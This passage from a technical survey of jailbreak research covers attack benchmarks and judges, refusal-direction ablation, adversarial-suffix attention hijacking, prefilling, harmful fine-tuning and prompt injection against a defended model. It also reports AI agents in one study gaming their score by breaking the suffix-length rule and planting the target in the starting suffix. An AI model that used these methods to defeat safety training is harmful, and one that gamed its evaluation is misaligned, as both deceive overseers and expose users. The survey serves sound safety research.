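Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, object that even StrongREJECT contains dual-use requests, such as one for a bot that automates hate speech on social media. If an attack deletes the word "hate", the model will explain how to build the bot, and the attacker gets what they need without overcoming any refusal. ClearHarm's 179 requests, all about weapons or malicious code, have only harmful uses. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that many jailbreaks that look strong on older sets extract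 much less from this one, but they give no figures. They also generated the requests by prompting a language model, a practice that Souly and colleagues blame for much of the repetition in earlier sets.

A suffix attack leaves the request unchanged, so it can't exploit rewording in this way. Ambiguous requests still inflate its score, because the model may answer some of them without an attack. Testers should always report the rate without an attack, which for some models in the UltraBreak experiments was as high as the rate under attack.

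### The judge

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if there are none. In 2025, Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three models, using AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests that GPT-4o had written. They scored the replies both with a list of refusal phrases and with GPT-4o, which decided whether each reply was actually harmful.

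| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase (%) | Harmful according to GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| | Coding | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| | Coding | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | AdvBench | – | 4.0 |
| | Coding | – | 12.3 |

On AdvBench, the phrase list overcounts successful attacks by about 30 points. On coding requests, it overcounts by 27 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct old results. The list was useless for gpt-oss because the model writes out its reasoning first and rarely uses a stock refusal in that reasoning.

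Tan and colleagues compared three models from three developers, which differ in much besides size, so their experiment can't show that larger models are harder to attack, as they conclude. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and robustness, but large differences between families. Each search by Tan and colleagues also tested only 20,000 candidates (200 steps with batches of 100), compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments, so the 4% success rate on gpt-oss may partly reflect the short search.

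A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate most when the model is robust. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks but also labels 30% of failed ones as successes. If an attack's true success rate is 60%, the measured rate is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate is $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 33\%$. A twelvefold difference between the two attacks therefore appears as a twofold difference.

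Souly and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets a 4 and a 3 scores $(0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625$. Calculating a success rate also requires a cut-off. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses a version of this scorer and counts 0.65 and above as success and 0.35 and below as failure, so this reply would be borderline. HarmBench instead counts a sincere attempt as a success even if the content is wrong. This separates a model's willingness from its ability, but it overstates what an attacker gains from a weak model.

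To compare judges, Souly and colleagues paid people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, including handwritten prompts and translations into rare languages. On a 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching scored replies 0.484 too high on average, while their own scorer rated them 0.012 too high. Phrase matching's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394). They explain this by showing that jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing often also make its answers worse.

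Chao and colleagues found that a list of refusal phrases agreed with expert labels on only 56% of 300 examples and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the non-jailbreak replies as jailbreaks. The second figure is somewhat unfair to the method because 100 of the examples were harmless questions, and a rule that only looks for refusals will flag ordinary answers to them.

Language-model judges do much better, but their measured accuracy varies between studies. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels on 78.3% of examples in Chao and colleagues' test, and on 92% of 2,000 replies labelled by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. The judge that Chao and colleagues recommend missed 5.5% of successful attacks in their own test and 42% in the test by Boreiko and colleagues, who suspect that the judge's instructions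 don't make clear which kinds of content count as harmful.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that need one. The best, JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on the first set and 3.9% on the second. JADES and the first set come from the same researchers, which might have given it an advantage there, but it also did best on the second set, which belongs to a rival judge.

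Mu's results also show that a judge can get the overall rate roughly right while mislabelling many individual replies. The second set has 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people marked 73 as successes. JailbreakBench's judge was right about 85.5% of the replies, but only 64.7% of those it flagged as successes were real. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 replies, of which some 30 were failures, and missed about 18 successes. Because these errors partly offset each other, the reported ASR would be 26% instead of 22%.

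### Limits on compute and on the text

Attackers can spend their effort in different ways, so a fair comparison needs a common unit. Counting steps favours attacks with expensive steps, and counting minutes favours whoever has the faster chip. Boreiko and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that the model performs. A common approximation for a model with $P$ parameters processing $n$ tokens is

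$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2Pn, \qquad \text{backward pass} \approx 4Pn$$

A forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model with a 100-token input, including the target, takes about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs. One GCG step with 512 candidates needs 512 forward passes, plus a forward and a backward pass for the gradient, which together take as much compute as three forward passes. The total is $7.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per step and $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ for 500 steps. The gradient accounts for 0.6% of this.

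Boreiko and colleagues also limit how unnatural the attack text may be, so that gibberish and fluent prompts compete under the same rule. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion tokens. These counts give a probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ for every pair of neighbours, and the perplexity of a window of eight tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

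If every pair in the window has a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. The limit is 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. The window slides along the whole input, so a long, ordinary introduction can't hide a short stretch of gibberish. Pair counts apply the same rule to every target model and need only a table lookup, whereas perplexity measured with a language model depends on which model is used.

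The limit stopped ordinary GCG suffixes almost completely. Boreiko and colleagues then restricted GCG to token swaps that stay within the limit, and its average success rate over ten models was 24%, compared with 28% without the limit. The success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search fell from 89% to 82%. Attacks designed to produce readable prompts declined very little, but their success rates were already low. Under the limit, AutoDAN reached 19%, and PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request, reached 13%. Readable text is thus less of an advantage for an attack than it seemed, because a restricted token search can satisfy the same limit and succeed more often.

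A tighter limit would block more attacks but also more requests from honest users. Even the lenient limit rejects 29% of test requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish, because the counts come mainly from English text.

In these tests, random search wrapped the request in a handwritten template, while GCG added only its suffix. The large lead of random search over GCG therefore doesn't cleanly show how useful gradients are.

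### Thirty-three attacks and the agents that tried to beat them

*Claudini* (2026) removes such differences by comparing 33 published attacks, from the triggers of 2019 to TAO-Attack, at equal compute. It first strips out most of the parts that serve only to defeat refusals, such as handwritten templates, penalties for refusing and rewards from a judge. After the comparison, it has AI agents write new attacks designed to outperform the published ones.

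The task is to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The attack controls 15 input tokens, and the prompt contains no request. Each run has a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs, which by the formula above is enough for about 550 steps of GCG on a model with 7 billion parameters, ignoring the chat template.

Random targets isolate the optimiser's performance because they have no meaning to exploit. With a target such as "Sure, here is a packing list", an attack can lower the loss by hinting at the subject or making the model more likely to agree. Neither approach works for ten unrelated tokens, so the search has to raise the probability of each one. Researchers also know that a solution exists, because 15 tokens leave room for the target and an instruction to repeat it. However, the test does not measure whether a model goes on to comply. Random search without its template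 ranked near the bottom, with an average loss of 12.33 against 4.43 for GCG, which suggests that the template accounted for much of its performance in the earlier comparison. The REINFORCE version of GCG also did badly without the judge that made it strong against refusals.

An agent repeatedly reads the existing attacks and their results, writes a new optimiser, submits it for testing on a few training targets, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The main run used Claude Opus 4.6 for 100 experiments. It began on Qwen-2.5-7B and moved to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled.

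For a fair baseline, the researchers also tuned the 25 best published attacks with Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings, using 100 trials per attack on Qwen. The table shows average losses on new random targets, where lower is better. I-GCG here refers to a 2024 attack by Qizhang Li and colleagues, not Jia and colleagues' attack of the same name.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
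|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Qizhang Li's I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Tuning overfitted to both the targets and the model it used. I-GCG, the best attack after tuning, had a loss of 1.41 on the targets used for tuning but 2.24 on new ones. ADC's tuned settings improved the attack on Qwen but made it worse on all four other models. Tuning still helped plain GCG, which then beat all but two of the untuned attacks. Some published improvements on GCG may therefore be partly due to comparison with an untuned baseline.

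The agent's attack has the lowest average loss by a clear margin, and it did well on Llama-3-8B, which was not used to develop it. On Llama-2, tuned GCG did best and the agent's attack did worse than plain GCG, but losses varied so much between targets that this order is uncertain. On Gemma-2-2B, untuned ADC did best by far.

The agent worked on three models and Optuna on one, but this does not seem to fully explain why the agent's attack carries over better. The agent wrote version 15 while still working only on Qwen, and that version already averaged 1.88.

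Most of the gains came from recombining known parts. The decisive early step combined ADC's gradually sharpened token mixtures with a gradient adjustment from Qizhang Li's attack, and version 82 came from tuning that hybrid. An agent running on Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at essentially the same algorithm. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again. When Opus started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, so the agents depended heavily on the library of earlier work.

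The agents also sometimes gamed the score. In another run, once the agent stopped finding real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for favourable random seeds and started each search from the previous best suffix. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to under 0.03, but results on held-out tests did not improve. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 put the target itself into the starting suffix, which works because models readily repeat text in their prompt. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any genuine optimiser achieved, and the researchers excluded it. Testing on random targets therefore isolates the optimiser's performance only if the rules also control where the search starts.

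### From random tokens to a real attack, and what fifty cases can prove

The researchers also tested the new attacks on prompt injection, since a better optimiser for random strings might be useless in practice. They targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained by its developers to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. In each of 50 test cases, the user gives a harmless instruction, and planted text containing 20 optimised tokens must make the model output a fixed word instead. The best agent-written attacks succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 41 (82%) for the best tuned baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best attacks from Kimi and Opus succeeded in 92% and 84% of cases. The agents had developed these attacks on other models, without any injection task. In a separate run targeting an open guard model, agent-written attacks also beat the existing ones.

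The 100% figure probably overstates what an attacker who can only plant text could achieve. The tests fed tokens directly into the model and didn't check whether each suffix would produce the same tokens after being converted to text and tokenized again.

Fifty cases also leave room for luck. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases. For 95% confidence, $z = 1.96$:

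$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 50 successes in 50 cases, the Wilson interval is $(1.038 \pm 0.038)/1.077$, or about 93% to 100%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give a zero-width interval here, wrongly implying that the attack can never fail. With 41 successes, the Wilson interval is $(0.858 \pm 0.113)/1.077$, or about 69% to 90%.

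The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Both attacks were tested on the same 50 instructions, so they can be compared more directly, case by case. Their results differed on nine instructions, and the agent's attack was the one that succeeded on all nine. If the attacks were equally good, a split that lopsided in either direction would occur about one time in 256. Neither calculation accounts for the researchers having tried several attacks on these cases and singled out the best.

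Many smaller differences in reported success rates fail the same test. With one target wording, I-GCG succeeded in 46 of 50 cases, which gives an interval of about 81% to 97%. Another wording never failed, but its interval of 93% to 100% overlaps the first. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty requests from a set as repetitive as AdvBench carry less information than fifty distinct ones, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

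## What an optimised suffix does inside the model

An adversarial suffix that means nothing to a reader still changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes before it replies. Researchers have traced much of this change to the few chat-template tokens between the user's message and the reply, where a successful suffix weakens an internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. Comparing activations with and without a suffix shows only that the weaker signal and the jailbreak occur together, so experiments that alter the activations and check whether the reply changes are more informative.

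### The refusal direction

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer updates the list by adding a value to each number, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the last token's final list.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it at a given layer, they averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

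$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Anyone running the model can then add the direction to an activation $x$ or remove it. With $\hat r$ for the same direction scaled to length one, the two operations are

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the averages are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). Removing the part of an activation (2.5, 4) that lies along this direction leaves (0, 4).

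Removing the refusal direction from 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* gives the example of a request to list the benefits of yoga. On HarmBench, removing the direction worked at least as well as GCG and took far less computation, because it needs no search for each request.

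An attacker who can only send text cannot edit the residual stream, but text can still move it. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, checked this on a larger scale, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They measured a suffix's push away from refusal as

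$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}} \cdot r - a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot r$$

where $a$ is the activation at the end of the user's message. The three least successful suffixes for each model barely reduced its alignment with the refusal direction, while the three most successful reduced it a great deal. A larger push also predicts that a suffix will work on requests for which nobody optimised it.

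An optimised suffix changes more than refusal. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations at the last template token with and without a GCG suffix, using a library of directions that each represent a concept. Across models, the largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. The comparison cannot show which of these shifts, if any, cause the model to comply.

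### More than one direction

Averaging finds one direction that controls refusal, but there may be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for them by gradient descent on a vector in activation space. The loss rewarded a vector if removing it made the model answer harmful requests, if adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and if removing it left harmless answers unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such vectors:

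$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

If the directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ each control refusal, so does $2b_1 + b_2$. Removing a vector found by gradient descent had smaller side effects than removing the averaged direction. It lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 40% less on average.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore call directions independent only if intervening on one doesn't change the other's role. They found several refusal directions that meet this standard, so a model can have more than one refusal mechanism.

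Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

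Removing the safety direction was more selective. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The remaining refusals matter little to a jailbreaker, who only has to get past safety refusals.

Refusals of requests in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, are harder to explain with a single direction. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), removing the direction computed from ordinary English reversed at most 2% of refusals to leetspeak requests in small models that could read them. A direction can still have an effect on input unlike the text it was computed from, since removing one computed from Arabic reversed 51% of English refusals on Llama-3.2-3B. Something other than the English direction must therefore sustain the leetspeak refusals.

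### Separate signals for harm and for refusal

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. To distinguish these cases, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to analyse activations in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activation.

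Yeo and colleagues collected the features that influence refusal for seven categories of harm in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A few features appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama), and reversing these shared features made the models comply much more often than reversing the features specific to one category. They interpret the shared features as representing refusal and the specific ones as representing harm. To test whether harm leads to refusal, they reversed the harm features. This cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, whereas reversing random features cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

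Next, they looked at harmful requests reworded to seem innocent. They compared the activity of the refusal and harm features on each successful jailbreak with their activity on a blunt version of the same request that the model refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the jailbreak and the harm features only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the rewording also hid much of the harm from that model.

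Yeo and colleagues got these results with readable suffixes, containing words such as "satirical", because they found GCG ineffective on both models. The readable suffixes cut the refusal features' activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. But Ben-Tov and colleagues found working GCG suffixes for the chat versions of both models, so GCG's failure was probably due to the search rather than the models' robustness.

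Other evidence also suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction just after it, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction persists. In these models, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix added after a request can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can't remove any sign of harm there, and can only affect how later tokens use it.

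### The path from the suffix to the reply

Information moves between tokens only through attention. At each layer, a token's attention heads weight every earlier token and add up transformed copies of those tokens' activations in proportion to the weights. An experimenter can therefore cut a path between tokens by setting its attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero, a technique called attention knockout.

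Ben-Tov and colleagues tested which path through the model a jailbreak depends on. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, optimising each suffix for a single request, and then tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. From these they took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the suffix from influencing one later part of the sequence at a time.

Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens before the reply almost always made the attack fail, while blocking the path from the suffix to the words of the affirmative opening did so only occasionally. To test whether the template tokens matter only because the model predicts "Sure" there, the researchers also supplied an affirmative opening themselves (prefilling). For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template still stopped more than 60% of these attacks.

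A suffix must therefore do more than produce the target opening. Many of the suffixes also made prefilled attacks, in which the response already starts with that opening, more successful than a row of exclamation marks did. If the suffixes only made the model say "Sure, here is", they would have added nothing to these attacks.

Knockout shows that the path is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took 300 pairs of prompts in which both prompts made the same request but only one had a successful suffix. They ran the unsuccessful prompt and replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful run. This made the jailbreak succeed in most cases. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply raised the success rate slightly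 further.

Both prompts contain the same request, so the difference the patch carries over must come from the suffix. The suffix could produce this difference by adding information, by drawing attention away from the request, or both, and patching doesn't separate these effects.

### Attention hijacking

To measure both parts, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much of the attention output each part of the prompt supplies. Let $Y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes at the last template token in a given layer, added up over all heads, and let $Y$ be the sum of these vectors. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

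$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\big) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The groups' scores add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the rest of the prompt (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix's score is $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 2)/20 = 0.7$, the request's is 0.1, and the rest of the prompt's is 0.2.

In one example on Gemma, a working GCG suffix supplied most of the output in the later layers, while the request's contribution began to fade after about layer 7. This did not happen with a meaningless suffix that didn't work. This pattern of a suffix displacing the request has been called hijacking.

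They then compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds, including random text, formatting instructions and handwritten demands for an affirmative answer. On 30 harmful requests, with scores averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind. Handwritten jailbreaks evidently do not dominate the template tokens in the same way, so hijacking may be specific to optimised text.

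Suffixes that hijack the model more strongly also tend to be more universal, meaning that they work on more requests. Although each suffix was optimised for one request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Across 350 of the suffixes, the dominance score at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which the suffix worked, which leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The relationship held even when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

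Attack strings placed in front of the request seem to work differently. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful attacks of this kind, the request kept most of the attention in most layers. They measured attention at the tokens of the target response rather than at the template, and they counted only attention weights, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a string in front of the request can change the activations at the request's tokens, which a suffix cannot do, so the attack may depend less on drawing attention away from those tokens.

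### Strengthening and suppressing the hijacking

If hijacking makes suffixes universal, rewarding it during the search should produce better ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} - \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\ \sum_{i \in \text{suffix}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{template}} A_{j,i}$$

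Here $A_{j,i}$ is the weight that template token $j$ gives to suffix token $i$. The term needs no extra runs of the model, because the forward pass already computes these weights.

They also tried the reverse as a defence that requires no training. The software takes the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, finds the 1% with the highest attention weights, and shrinks those to a tenth of their size. It does this to every message, so it doesn't need to detect a suffix or find where it begins. The figures in the table are percentages. Universality is the average share of harmful requests on which a suffix works, and the last two columns come from a separate set of 1,500 GCG prompts.

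| Model | Universality, GCG | Universality, with attention term | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 | 60.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 60.0 | 16.3 |

The attention term multiplied universality by 4.5 on Llama, where ordinary suffixes rarely worked on other requests, but hardly changed it on Qwen, where ordinary suffixes already worked on other requests. An attacker with enough computation to optimise a separate suffix on each of ten requests could instead optimise one suffix on all ten together. The best of ten separate suffixes made with the attention term beat this joint suffix in all three repetitions on Llama and Qwen, and in two of three on Gemma. However, the attacker would have to test all ten to find the best one, and on Gemma only 6% of the separate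 suffixes beat the joint one.

Suppression cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. It lowered scores by at most about one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and about two on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary instructions. The fall in attack success is good causal evidence that strong attention to the user's text matters for these suffixes. It is much weaker evidence of the method's value as a defence, because the attacker optimised every suffix against the unprotected model.

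The two practical tests covered three models, but the knockout, patching and dominance experiments all used Gemma 2 2B. That model is far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, and these experiments don't show whether the same path carries an attack in a model a hundred times its size.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

The template tokens come immediately before the reply, and safety training has most of its effect at the very start of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured, at each position $k$, how far an aligned model's prediction differs from that of the same model before alignment:

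$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \big\Vert\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The KL divergence between the aligned and unaligned models is zero when both give every token the same probability. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the unaligned one would.

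A few words of refusal at the start of a reply are enough to make even an unaligned model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by help, and the models had learned this before any safety training.

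Qi and colleagues argue that safety training takes a shortcut, teaching the model little more than to open with a refusal. People who write example conversations don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover. Consistent with this, 96.1% of Llama 2's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

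Conversely, prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the aligned models' share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50% as the prefilled part grew longer. GCG has a similar effect through the user's prompt. Fine-tuning also exploits the weakness. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first few tokens.

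Safety training can be more or less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a standard preference-training method still made unsafe text less likely 20 to 100 tokens into the reply, although a staged version of the training did so 2.7 times as strongly. A model that continues a harmful answer may also still carry a signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly as the reply got longer. The activations at the last word of the model's own text separated them much less well. Models thus seem to combine information about whether a conversation is harmful at the template tokens, which would explain why a suffix has to act there.

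### Attacks aimed at the refusal direction

If a suffix works by weakening the refusal direction, an attacker should be able to optimise a suffix for that directly, without using an affirmative target. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tried this on Llama 2 7B, using GCG's search with a loss computed from the model's activations. Each method had 200 steps to find one universal suffix, which the researchers then tested on new harmful requests. The figures are percentages of replies.

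| Method | No refusal phrase | Unsafe according to LlamaGuard | Harmful according to HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix against the direction at one layer and token | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Suffix against it at all layers and tokens | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direct removal of the direction | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Optimising against the direction works almost as well as removing it by the first measure, but hardly works at all by the other two. The suffixes stopped the model from using its stock refusals but rarely got a harmful answer. The suffix that targeted every layer and token scored highest on the first measure, so the researchers conclude that refusal is spread across the network. But that measure is the weakest of the three, and HarmBench's judge rated the same suffix below the one aimed at a single point.

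The experiment doesn't refute the causal account either, because 200 steps were too few for even ordinary GCG to produce an answer that either judge counted. Direct removal also changes the activations at every layer and token, including those in the reply, far more precisely than twenty words of text can.

Ball and colleagues ran a gentler test on Llama 3.2 1B. They kept GCG's affirmative target and added a reward for pushing activations away from refusal. Without the reward, 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs produced a jailbreak, compared with 855 at the best of six reward weights. The two largest weights produced only 373 and 406, presumably because the reward then outweighed the target. Rewarding movement at right angles to the refusal direction also helped at a low weight, raising successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. The success rates are all under 3%, and the researchers picked the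 best weight after seeing the results, but the right-angle test suggests that useful changes can lie outside the refusal direction.

The opposite intervention is to strengthen the refusal signal to counteract a suffix. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did this on Mistral 7B with a detector that switches on the extra signal when a request looks harmful. The paper optimised a separate GCG suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. The detector responded to all 100 prompts despite the suffixes, so a signal of harm was still present in each. Strengthening refusal cut GCG's success rate by more than half, to 18%, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

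## Whether an attack carries over to other models

Ball and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer. In transfer between requests, a suffix optimised for one request also works on another request to the same model, which saves the attacker computing time. In transfer between models, the suffix works on a model that was not used in the search, so an attacker could use a model with published weights to find suffixes that work on closed models. Transfer between requests is common, but transfer between models depends heavily on which models are involved.

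### From one request to another

Universal suffixes are optimised to work across many requests, but suffixes optimised for a single request often work on others too. Ball and colleagues found some that failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others. They also found that some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and that some suffixes worked on many requests. Of the four models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B showed the most transfer between requests, and Llama 3.2 1B showed much less.

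In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether suffixes still work on requests unlike the ones they were optimised on. They optimised suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests, then tried them on 25 other AdvBench requests and four further sets, including one about hate speech. On four models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, the suffixes worked better on the unseen AdvBench requests than on those used in the search. They also worked well on three of the four further sets, but less well on the other. All the requests were of similar length, so the suffixes might work less well after longer ones.

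A low loss on the original request does not reliably indicate that a suffix will work on other requests. In tests on Mistral-7B, *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. The most universal suffix worked on 93.1% of other requests despite a loss of 2.04 on its own request. *AnchorRep* hypothesises that long optimisation fits a suffix to the wording of one request. Alternatively, the high-loss suffixes may have come from harder requests, which need a stronger push against refusal.

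### The commercial chatbots of 2023

The belief that suffixes transfer between models comes largely from Zou and colleagues. They optimised suffixes on 25 requests using two versions of Vicuna and, in one run, two versions of Guanaco as well. Both models are derived from LLaMA. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
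|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
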